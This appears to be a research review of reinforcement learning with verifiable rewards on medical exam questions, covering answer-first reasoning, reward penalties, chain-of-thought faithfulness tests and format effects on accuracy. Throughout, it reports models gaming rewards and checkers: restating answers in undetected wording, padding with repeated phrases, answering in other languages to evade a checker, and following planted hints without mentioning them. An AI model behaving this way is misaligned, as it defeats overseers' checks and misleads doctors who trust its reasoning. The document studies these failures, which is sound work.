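On the MedQA test questions, the model trained with RLVR did about as well as a baseline that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the same questions and answer keys. On the health section of MMLU-Pro, which was not used in training, it scored about 8 percentage points higher than the baseline. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the section has 818 questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the baseline relied on shortcuts and that RLVR taught the model reasoning that carries over to other questions.

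However, the baseline had learned to answer without reasoning. The gap could therefore come from the training method or from what the RLVR model writes before answering. A model fine-tuned on worked explanations would be a fairer baseline. It would also help to make the RLVR model answer immediately and measure how much of its advantage remained.

The number of options may matter too. MMLU-Pro questions have more options than the MedQA questions both models trained on, and Guo and colleagues found that such a mismatch lowers accuracy. A model that learned to output a letter directly might lose more accuracy than one that first names a treatment and then picks the matching letter, but nobody seems to have tested this.

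### Penalties that failed

Zhang and colleagues tried penalising outputs that revealed the answer early, but the model began revealing it in other words. They saw similar patterns in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, and suggest that a still larger model, or one already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, might behave better.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a penalty for wrong answers, which would remove the bonus that correctly formatted wrong answers get in the worked example. Accuracy fell slightly, and the model stated its answer in the reasoning section more often. They don't explain why. One possibility is that the penalty made the answer letter a larger part of the reward, and so strengthened whatever already favoured early answers.

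### Is answering first reward hacking?

The case for calling it hacking starts with the prompt, which told the model to think and then answer. A language model writes from left to right, so nothing it wrote after "ketotifen eye drops" can have helped it choose ketotifen. Any later explanation justifies a choice already made, and will mislead a doctor who reads it as how the model reached the answer. The model may also have lost the benefit of working through a difficult case.

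Zhang and colleagues link the behaviour to the short list of possible answers, and say it had not been seen in mathematics or programming. Two tasks outside medicine fit that explanation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model labelled posts true or false, and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to pick the better of two research ideas, with rewards for the answer and the format. Late in training, outputs grew very long and the reward collapsed. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the tags and the label, and the reward recovered to about its earlier level.

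That recovery also supports the opposite view. If a model scores as well with nine tokens as it did with a full page, the page was contributing little to the score. The medical results hint at the same thing, since the baseline that never reasoned matched the RLVR model on MedQA. A model may already know that ketotifen treats allergic eyes, as an experienced doctor would, and the rule did not reward writing more. In the image models that Lai and colleagues trained to answer directly, a bare letter is not hacking, because the designers asked for it.

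It isn't even clear that answering first raises the reward, which reward hacking by definition does. An early answer and a late one earn the same if the letter is right. Several features of the training favour short outputs for reasons that have nothing to do with finding the key:

- A short output offers fewer chances to break the layout.
- Zhang and colleagues charge the model a small penalty at every token for drifting from the original model, and this tends to add up over a long output.
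- Their update divides by the length of the output, so each token of a short correct answer gets a stronger push than each token of a long one.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts reasoning as a shortcut if the answer passes only because of a hint or a loophole in the checker, and fails once the hint or loophole is removed. The ketotifen answer is not a shortcut by this test, because it would pass a perfect check of the letter.

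Some early answers also occur without any reward. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on training models with other models' reasoning, calls reasoning answer-first if the correct answer appears in its first fifth. In one comparison, 47.4% of the reasoning was answer-first when the model could see the answer, and 26.6% was when a model couldn't. A study of reward hacking therefore needs to measure the answer-first rate before training as well as after. The measure would also need adapting for multiple-choice questions, because a model that assesses each option in order will mention the correct answer early whenever it is A.

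Both interpretations fit what Zhang and colleagues observed. Deciding between them for a particular model requires altering its reasoning and checking whether its answer changes.

In the fifth stage, the model does reason before it answers, but in the wrong place. This is inconvenient for a program or a doctor who looks only between the tags, but it may improve the answer. Other models have also reasoned in the wrong place when they were not supposed to reason at all. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes models that learn to choose between reasoning and answering directly, and finds that, under a simple reward, answers labelled as direct grow much longer during training.

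In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with an empty reasoning section inserted before each answer. The 8-billion-parameter model began to reason in its answer instead. Its average output grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. When they restored the small part of its internal activity that separates its reasoning mode from its direct mode to its values from before this training, 75% of the gain disappeared. At least in mathematics, reasoning in the answer section can improve accuracy.

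### A composite reward

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, set out to suppress both behaviours. They subtract two penalties from the basic reward:

total reward = 1.0 × basic reward − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × layout penalty

The basic reward is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. (The definition leaves out right answers in the wrong format.)

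For the early-answer penalty, Tarek and Beheshti wrote a list of phrases that state an answer, such as "the correct answer is". A separate language model converts each phrase and the whole reasoning section into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The penalty equals the section's highest similarity to any phrase, if that similarity exceeds a threshold. The layout penalty is a fixed amount that applies when the model being trained writes more than a set number of words before the opening reasoning tag.

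If the one-sentence answer about ketotifen has a similarity of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. A careful argument gets 1 if it is for ketotifen and 0 if it is for the wrong drops. The penalty therefore gives a correct answer a higher reward when it includes reasoning, but a bare correct answer still scores higher than a reasoned wrong one. Even with both penalties at full strength, and assuming a fixed layout penalty of 1, a correct output would keep a reward of 0.2.

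A more basic weakness of the early-answer detector is that it doesn't check where the answer appears. The list includes "We can conclude the answer is," even though that is a good way to end an argument. A section that opens with the answer and then rambles for 300 words may go undetected, because the remaining text dilutes the similarity. The detector seems to catch very short sections more than early answers.

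### What the composite reward changed

Tarek and Beheshti trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. The figures are percentages, and violations are outputs that either detector flagged:

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA violations | MMLU-Pro health accuracy | MMLU-Pro health violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
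| Llama, untrained | 41 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 41 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| Llama, composite reward | 42 | 6 | 15 | 36 |
| Qwen, untrained | 10 | 60 | 12 | 57 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 34 | 23 | 19 | 45 |
| Qwen, composite reward | 40 | 5 | 19 | 20 |

The clearest result is the fall in Qwen's violations, from 23% to 5% on MedQA and from 45% to 20% on MMLU-Pro. These drops are too large to be chance, even with 200 questions. Qwen's gain in accuracy on MedQA, from 34% to 40%, is not. (Untrained Qwen scored 10% where guessing would give 25%, so many of its answers were probably unreadable rather than wrong.)

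On MMLU-Pro, the second benchmark, Llama's accuracy fell from 20% to 15% and its violations rose from 32% to 36%, the worst figures of the three versions. Tarek and Beheshti attribute this to the wider knowledge that MMLU-Pro requires. That might explain the lower accuracy, but not why a model trained to keep to a layout broke it more often. Both changes are small enough to be chance. On MedQA, the composite reward roughly halved Llama's violations compared with fine-tuning, but they remained above the untrained model's 3%.

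The paper's error ranges are hard to use. It reports fine-tuned Qwen's accuracy as 0.34 ± 0.47, but the 0.47 matches the spread of individual right and wrong marks and is a poor guide to the uncertainty in the average. For an average over 200 questions, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way.

It is also unclear how the fine-tuned models were trained. Tarek and Beheshti say that these models use RLVR without the new penalties, but the procedure they describe is ordinary fine-tuning on formatted examples. If these models had no reinforcement learning, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

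In a further test, nearly all the improvement from the composite reward came from its limit on words before the reasoning tag. Without the composite reward, 13% of outputs had too much text before the tag, and the early-answer detector flagged at most 1%. With it, the figures were 2% and 0%. The early-answer penalty would rarely have applied, either because these models rarely answered early or because the detector missed it when they did.

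The same detectors set the penalties and measured the violation rates, so a model that had learned to reveal its answer in words they don't detect, as Zhang and colleagues' model did, would have counted as a success.

Tarek and Beheshti sought outside confirmation by having GPT-4o and MedGemma-4B judge responses to 50 questions. For the model trained with the composite reward, the correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.31 for accuracy, 0.06 for the quality of the reasoning, 0.02 for format and zero for reward hacking and answer leakage. Two judges can agree and still have a correlation near zero if they give nearly every response the same score. MedGemma-4B rated one response compliant even though it began with the answer and had an explanation outside the tags. That response also gave a diagnosis of salicylate poisoning for a man whose salicylate level was normal.

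In a survey, 15 people without clinical training compared ten pairs of responses and said which followed the format better. They chose the trained Llama model 74 times and the untrained one 25 times, and answered "both" or "neither" the rest of the time. They therefore chose the trained model about three times as often, although the paper reports more than five times. Since the comparison was with the untrained model, the preference may come from the fine-tuning.

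### Later attempts

The problem in the worked group was that wrong answers earned some reward for their layout. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that searches medical sources over many steps. The model learned to force out an answer, right or wrong, before it ran out of room, so that it could collect the format reward. The revised reward is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format and 0 for any wrong answer. Suppose one of the four untidy outputs in the worked group had also chosen the correct answer. Under this rule its advantage would be +1.46, against +1.97 for the tidy correct answer and −0.57 for everything else. Under the three-level rule it would get the same −0.90 as the other untidy outputs. The drawback is that a model that never answers correctly learns nothing about layout. The program also needs a way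 to read an answer that isn't where it should be.

Zhang and colleagues had suggested penalising reasoning that is too short, whereas *Gazal-R1* describes first penalising outputs that were too long. Under that penalty, the average length fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465, and some of the shorter answers were badly written or appeared to contain made-up content. The developers then switched to a reward that favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, to encourage further exploration when the model is stuck. The model began to repeat phrases to gain length, so they added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. Later in training, the model temporarily put nearly every word in bold and added filler, then recovered.

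Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARity*, check whether a model's reasoning agrees with its answer. They found that as ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Chinese law exams, the share of outputs whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option went from 7% to 31%. For the first 500 questions, their method rewards the model for assessing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is right. After that, it rewards correct answers and penalises outputs if a small language model can't find clear judgements in the reasoning, or finds that they don't match the final choice.

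The first stage is itself a layout reward. Lin and colleagues need it because the small model can detect a contradiction only if the reasoning includes a clear verdict on each option. They warn that without this stage, the penalty could push the model being trained towards superficial reasoning.

They also rebuild easy questions. A program splits the options into separate statements, mixes statements from different questions and asks which are correct, so the model can't stop at the first option it recognises. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,272 MedQA questions, in per cent:

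| Training | Correct | Consistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 88.7 | 42.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 81.3 | 57.8 |
| With the two-stage consistency method | 62.3 | 89.3 | 59.7 |
| With rebuilt questions | 65.3 | 89.0 | 62.4 |
| With both | 66.2 | 89.5 | 63.3 |

Ordinary training also reduced the consistency of the reasoning in medicine, though by much less than in law. The two-stage method restored consistency but slightly lowered accuracy, and most of the final gain came from the rebuilt questions. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than the one used in training, checked consistency for this table, which avoids the circularity in the study by Tarek and Beheshti. Consistency is still a modest standard, because the single sentence about ketotifen meets it, and so does a confident argument from an invented allergy.

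*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) takes the more ambitious approach of scoring each step of the reasoning, using a second model as the scorer, on the five-option version of MedQA. When the reward was the average step score, it rose almost to its maximum of 1, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below where it started. A model can raise the average by adding good steps without fixing the bad ones. For example, three steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7, and adding three more at 0.9 raises the average to 0.8. When the reward was instead the lowest step score, it stayed at about 0.73 to 0.75 and accuracy improved.

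With open answers, closing one loophole has sometimes led to another. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a model to answer patients' questions and used a second model to check its claims against medical sources. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the trained model first gave very short answers, which contain few claims to get wrong. When Ji and colleagues countered that, it avoided searching for sources, and then it answered in languages other than English, which the checker's English instructions didn't cover. Their penalties include −0.5 for a missing answer tag and −0.3 for an answer under 50 characters, but their printed example of a very short answer has 85 characters, so it would avoid the length penalty. With all the countermeasures in place, every output had the right tags, but the answers were no closer to doctors' answers than those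 of a model trained with a small, simple checker.

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), which cites Tarek and Beheshti, reports two more shortcuts from training on open diagnosis. Models added rare diseases to their list for every patient to raise the chance of a match, and they gave diagnoses so broad that the checker accepted them for many diseases. To discourage vague diagnoses, the checker also compares the model's diagnosis with those the patient's doctors considered and rejected, which act like the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The model receives a penalty if its diagnosis matches most of those as well.

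## How can one tell whether the written reasoning led to the answer?

Reasoning that comes before the answer didn't necessarily produce it, because the model may have settled on an option before it wrote a word. A reader can ask three separate things about the reasoning:

- Correctness: are the medical statements true, and do they fit the patient?
- Consistency: do they support the option the model chose?
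- Causal role: would the model have chosen another option if the reasoning had been different or missing?

Suppose a model reasons about the pregnant patient as the examiners presumably intended, from her symptoms to a bladder infection to nitrofurantoin, and chooses that drug. A doctor would accept every step. But if the model still chooses nitrofurantoin when a researcher deletes the argument, or replaces it with one for a kidney infection and ceftriaxone, then the argument didn't determine the choice. The model may have memorized the question, used a cue in the options, or recalled the drug from its training without needing the argument.

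In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call such text decorative. They reserve "unfaithful" for reasoning that also misdescribes how the model reached its answer, which is harder to show. Decorative reasoning may still help a doctor check the answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The most common causal test goes like this:

1. The model answers normally, and the researcher saves its reasoning.
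2. The researcher keeps only the first 10% of the text, adds the marker that ends the reasoning section, and makes the model answer at once.
3. The researcher repeats this with longer portions and compares the forced answers with the final one.

These accuracies are invented:

| Share of reasoning kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 34% |
| 50% | 76% | 58% |
| 100% | 77% | 77% |

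The last 90% of the text adds two percentage points of accuracy for model A and 43 for model B, so most of what model A writes seems to contribute little. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should also force an answer with no reasoning at all, because the decisive step may be in the first 10%. The researcher should then check how many individual answers changed, because accuracy would also rise from 75% to 77% if the later text corrected 12% of the answers and spoiled 10%.

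*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reported early experiments of this kind, and others that inserted mistakes into the reasoning or replaced it with filler. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks. It depended most on two logical reasoning benchmarks, possibly because the model could not do those tasks well without writing out its reasoning.

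### Early answers as a sign of reward hacking

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned the cut-off test into a detector called TRACE. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that exploits one can earn the reward after very little of its reasoning. TRACE plots the average reward against the share of reasoning kept and uses the area under the curve as a score. Averaging the three rows of the invented table gives rough scores of 0.76 for model A and 0.56 for model B. TRACE flags a response as hacked if its score exceeds the same model's average before training.

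To test the detector, Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The trained models often wrote plausible working and then gave the planted answer.

One evaluation compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector finds most hacked responses and raises few false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model with planted answers, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, and the larger model scored about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

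These loopholes are much cruder than the cues in a medical exam. Wang and colleagues mention that models relied less on their reasoning after training on closed-ended questions, including multiple-choice ones, and suggest that the models were probably guessing from the candidate answers. They give no figures for this.

TRACE could also produce both false positives and false negatives on medical questions. A model that learned more medicine in training would recall more answers immediately, which would raise its score above the threshold even if it used no shortcut. A model that ruled out doxycycline and ciprofloxacin one sentence at a time, without ever considering the patient's symptoms, might need most of its text to reach the correct answer, so its score would stay below the threshold.

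### Recall or shortcut?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Reasoning Theater* that the accuracy of early answers depends on the question. They forced DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to answer at successive points in their reasoning, and used another model to identify when the written reasoning indicated an answer. On MMLU, which they describe as mostly recall, the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the other model could identify the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers were much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the reasoning went on.

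They also trained a small classifier to predict the final answer from DeepSeek-R1's internal activity. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the classifier was at least 90% confident from start to finish. Those responses contained about half as many changes of mind and sudden realisations per step as the rest, so when the model wrote that it was reconsidering, the doubt was often real. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) likewise found that answers forced partway through the reasoning often settle early, and that much of the later text doesn't change them.

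Many medical exam questions test recall too, especially the short ones in MedMCQA, so an early answer on those need not be a shortcut.

Running the same cut-off test on the open-answer version helps separate recall from use of the options. Suppose a model scores 75% on four-option questions after 10% of its reasoning. If it scores 68% at the same point without options, early recall plus blind guessing can account for the whole result. If it scores only 35% without options, recall and guessing would produce a score of about 51%, and the other 24 points depend on seeing the options.

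A comparison before and after training shows whether RLVR changed any of this. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, made one on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithms. They cut the reasoning at every token and calculated:

causal importance = average over all cuts of D(p at the cut, p after the full reasoning)

Here p is the probability the model gives to its eventual answer, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A causal importance near zero means the answer was about as likely before the reasoning as after it.

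With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RLVR lowered the causal importance of the reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks, and causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency, which is whether a second model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. Where both measures ended low, copies trained to answer directly scored similarly to those trained with reasoning, about five points higher on average. On the other tasks, the copies trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher. RLVR therefore had no consistent effect on whether the reasoning influenced the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found a more general decline in faithfulness when models were trained on images and text with reinforcement learning.

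On eight puzzles where causal importance was close to zero, fine-tuning on 64 worked explanations before RLVR raised it to about 0.4. Adding causal importance to the reward also raised it, without reducing accuracy. Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic about such rewards because they expect that penalising early answers would teach a model to hide its shortcut until the end of the text. Yu and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because rewarding causal importance generally improved sufficiency too, but their tasks had no planted loophole for a model to hide.

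### Altering the reasoning or the case

Another causal test is to insert an error into the reasoning. The researcher takes the sound argument for nitrofurantoin, changes "no kidney tenderness" to "marked kidney tenderness", and lets the model continue. If the answer changes to ceftriaxone, the altered text influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have detected the error and solved the case again from the question, which is still in its input.

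Xu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted a step, changed a decisive word, swapped neighbouring steps or added a neutral sentence. For 11 of the models, average accuracy across these edits stayed within 1.6 points of the original. GPT-4o scored 85% with and without the edits, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medical reasoning, went from 55% to 56%.

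This shows that the models could do without the original text, but they may still have used it the first time, since they could work the answer out again. Including the neutral sentence, which nobody would expect to matter, also dilutes the average. It would be more informative to count how often an error that points to ceftriaxone produces ceftriaxone as the answer. Still, a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. Among nine open models, asking for written reasoning changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 points compared with asking for the answer alone.

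Xu and colleagues also edited the questions by reversing the severity of an illness, negating a finding or changing the patient's age or sex. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B kept writing about the acute form and still chose acetazolamide. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer.

That figure needs careful interpretation because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% both judged that the original key still held or that the case was ambiguous. The stronger evidence is that the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases, though a doctor might also leave out a detail that doesn't affect treatment.

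In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues had three commercial models answer 100 MedQA questions and quote the evidence for each step of their reasoning. They then blacked out the quoted words in the question, one step's evidence at a time, and had the model start again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This much-cited figure measures whether each piece of evidence was indispensable, although *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) presents it as a test of the reasoning steps.

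Exam cases often repeat their evidence. In the printed example, the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence says that the baby has been hospitalized several times with bacterial infections.

For ChatGPT-5, harmful removals outnumbered helpful ones by nearly two to one, although Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removals helped more often than they hurt. Removals corrected 31% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its right ones, but it had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones. The net harm fits the fall in its accuracy from 92% to 90%.

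### Planting a misleading hint

The hint test checks whether the written reasoning mentions a known influence on the answer. The researcher records the model's normal answer, then asks the same question with a false hint such as "the correct answer is B". If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the choice.

Afolabi and colleagues did this with the same 100 questions. The figures are percentages:

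| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Reasoning mentioned using the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 |

Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time, whether or not its reasoning mentioned the hint. It never mentioned a correct hint. The prompt allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to mention a hint, and mentions were identified using a list of phrases.

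*MedOmni-45°* (2025) tests seven models with several kinds of hint. According to Afolabi and colleagues, none of the models combined high accuracy with safe behaviour under hints. An explicit hint is a poor substitute for the cues in exam questions, because a model trained to follow instructions has some reason to rely on what the user tells it. A conspicuously long wrong option would be closer to a real exam cue.

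Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still have influenced the answer. A hint towards ceftriaxone might lead a model to argue for a kidney infection, and that argument might then lead it to ceftriaxone. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests for this by replacing the whole argument with three dots while leaving the hint in place. If the answer changes, the argument contributed to the original answer.

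### Who checks whether the reasoning is correct?

None of these tests shows whether the reasoning is medically sound. Judging that takes a knowledgeable reader, and clinicians don't always agree. Their agreement is usually measured with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Two clinicians working with Xu and colleagues judged whether 75 changed answers were harmful. One said yes for 17.3% and the other for 33.3%, with a kappa of 0.39. Five physicians who rated answers to patients' questions for Afolabi and colleagues reached a reliability of 0.49 on a similar scale. Both panels judged answers, and individual reasoning steps may be easier or harder to agree on.

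Because clinicians' time is expensive, many researchers have a language model grade the reasoning steps. In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a model judge and a medical student graded 355 steps and agreed substantially on the main score (kappa = 0.709), but the comparison used only one student. For medical calculations, *From Scores to Steps* (2025) reports that a model agreed with experts on 78.3% to 97.8% of judgements, depending on the stage of the calculation. Its grader also caught a response that reached the right number through several invented intermediate facts.

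Percentages like these can make a judge look more reliable than it is. If 90% of the steps are correct, a judge that approves every step agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches no errors, and its kappa is 0.

A judge may do better when it can compare the written reasoning with a reference. For *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), ten medical experts wrote agreed reasoning for each question, and one version of the judge could consult it. But such a judge may mark down valid reasoning that differs from the experts'.

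Agreement between a model judge and clinicians on one criterion doesn't guarantee agreement on others. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five model judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating each criterion separately. For example, a judge may be reliable at assessing whether symptoms support a bladder infection but not whether treatment should wait for a urine culture. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that none of the 49 studies it reviewed had tested judges separately on different kinds of clinical reasoning, such as diagnosis and choice of treatment.

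## How much of an accuracy gain comes from learning the answer format?

If a grading program looks for a letter in a box and the model writes "I would give nitrofurantoin", the answer counts as wrong. A model that learns to use the box will score higher without learning any medicine.

### Splitting the gain

measured accuracy = extraction rate × accuracy among extracted answers

The extraction rate is the share of outputs from which the program can read an answer. In this invented example, training doubles the score:

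| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate | 50% | 98% |
| Accuracy among extracted answers | 60% | 62% |
| Measured accuracy | 30% | 60.8% |

If only the extraction rate had changed, the model would have scored 98% × 60% = 58.8%. So 28.8 of the 30.8 points come from extraction and the other 2 from better answers. (Changing the accuracy first gives 29.8 and 1, so the split depends slightly on the order.)

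This split assumes that the unreadable outputs would have been right as often as the readable ones, which is often doubtful. A model may format its answer properly on easy questions but ramble on hard ones. Suppose only 40% of the unreadable outputs contained the right choice. The model was then choosing correctly 50% of the time before training, and training improved it by about 12 points rather than 2. If 70% of them contained the right choice, the model was choosing correctly 65% of the time before training, and training made it slightly worse. Some unreadable outputs contain no answer because the model reached its length limit before it finished reasoning.

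A study comparing answer formats in 15 general and medical models allows a similar calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model was asked for a ranked list of possible answers, and an output counted as right if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the list. Accuracy was 63.0% with a plain prompt and 27.2% with a prompt that told the model to reason first. With the plain prompt, the lists averaged 2.98 items when empty lists were included and 3.00 when they were excluded, so about 99% of outputs contained a readable list. With the reasoning prompt, the averages were 1.16 and 2.66, so about 44% did.

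Among readable lists, accuracy was therefore about 63% with the plain prompt and 62% with the reasoning prompt. Nearly all of the 36-point drop came from failed answer extraction. The two figures differ by at most about 2 points on each of the four exam sets, so in this case the readable lists don't seem to have come from easier questions.

### A model that scored below chance

The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways, using the questions that Liu and colleagues had chosen for AlphaMed. They tested it on MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and the health section of MMLU-Pro, in the original form and in an open-answer version. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the questions so that they made sense without options, and then judged the open answers, accepting different wordings of the key. These are the average scores in per cent:

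| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | With options | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 13.43 | 43.19 |
| Untrained, reasoning prompt | 31.24 | 43.35 |
| After RLVR on questions with options | 39.34 | 46.33 |

Accuracy in the options column nearly tripled between the first and last rows, a gain of 25.9 points, but 17.8 of those points come from changing the prompt, which does not change the model. A paper that reported only those two rows could attribute the whole gain to RLVR. The open-answer score rose by only about 3 points.

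The 13.43% accuracy is also below the roughly 17% that guessing would average, given that two of the exam sets usually have four options and the other two have up to ten. Misleading distractors can push a model below chance, but the more likely reason here is that the scoring program could not read many of its answers. The program required an exact match with the letter in the answer key, so a boxed answer containing only the drug's name would presumably have been marked wrong.

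Results from related models support this explanation. With the same plain prompt, the 3-billion-parameter version of the model scored 48.1% on MedQA and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 59.2%, but the 7-billion-parameter version scored 18.0%. It is hard to see why a model of intermediate size would know so much less medicine. With the reasoning prompt it scored 49.1%, almost the same as the 49.4% that Lin and colleagues measured for it before their training. If its readable answers under the plain prompt were right about half the time, the program could read only about 36% of them. (The untrained Qwen model that scored 10% in the composite reward study probably had the same problem.)

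Even with the reasoning prompt, the untrained model's score may understate its ability. Its outputs on questions with options averaged 2,393 tokens and varied widely in length, up to a limit of 8,192. After RLVR they averaged 204. Some of the untrained model's long outputs probably never reached an answer, so part of the remaining 8-point gain may come from learning to stop generating.

### An exam on which every model fails

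The MedMCQA column of the results looks wrong. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-4.1-mini scored 18.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 18.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.8%, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.3% on MedQA. When Cocchieri and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on MedMCQA with the questions hidden, it scored 41.4%.

The researchers may have graded the models against wrong answers. They used MedMCQA's 6,150 test questions, whose answers the dataset's makers withheld, and the public files have −1 in place of each answer. In Python, item −1 of a list is the last item, so a program that looked up the answers this way would treat D as correct for every question. D is the real answer to 19.7% of MedMCQA's validation questions, so a model that answered everything correctly would score about 20% under this grading, close to what the strongest models got.

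This is an inference from the pattern of scores, but if it is correct, the MedMCQA results with options measure almost no medical knowledge. They would also pull every average in the options column towards the same value and make real gains look smaller. The open-answer version may have the same problem. GPT-4.1-mini classified only 35% of the MedMCQA questions as suitable for conversion, compared with 85% to 97% in the other three sets. MedQA is a safer basis for detailed comparisons.

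### The gain depends on the baseline prompt

The researchers applied the same RLVR training to other starting models, including OpenThinker3, a general reasoning model, and m1, a medical model that had learned from a larger model's reasoning. These are MedQA accuracies with options, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before, plain prompt | Before, reasoning prompt | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.1 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
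| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.0 | 49.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 73.2 | 68.3 | 75.9 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 48.2 | 3.5 | 56.8 |
| m1-7B | 64.1 | 53.7 | 76.3 |

All the scores after training come from the reasoning prompt, but the measured gain depends on which prompt is used before training. OpenThinker3 appears to gain 53 points when the reasoning prompt is used both times. This overstates its improvement, because its untrained outputs with that prompt averaged about 7,500 tokens, close to the limit, and few of them can have ended in a readable answer. Measured from the plain prompt, the gain is under 9 points. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the plain prompt overstates the improvement, giving a gain of 49 points compared with 18 from the reasoning prompt.

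Each trained model scores 2 to 18 points higher than the better of its two baselines. With 1,273 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the gains for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B are hard to distinguish from chance. The gains for the other three models are clear, although the baselines used only two prompts, and a third might have raised them further.

### What was left after the format

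The measure E helps break down the 18 points by comparing accuracy with options to the accuracy that open-answer knowledge plus blind guessing would produce. Calculating E requires Qwen2.5-7B's open-answer scores on MedQA, which were 46.8% before training and 50.4% after, both with the reasoning prompt.

- Before training, 46.8% knowledge plus guessing among four options predicts a score of 60.1%. The model scored 49.1%, or 11 points less.
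- After training, the prediction is 62.8%. The model scored 66.9%, or about 4 points more.

About 11 of the 17.8 points therefore brought the model up to the level expected from its open answers before training. Another 3 or so reflect better open answers, and about 4 depend on seeing the options, which the model may compare sensibly or use for shortcuts. The 11 points are probably a format gain, since a model that can name the right treatment unaided should not do worse when that treatment is one of the options. But distractors can mislead a model, so some of those points may come from resisting them better.

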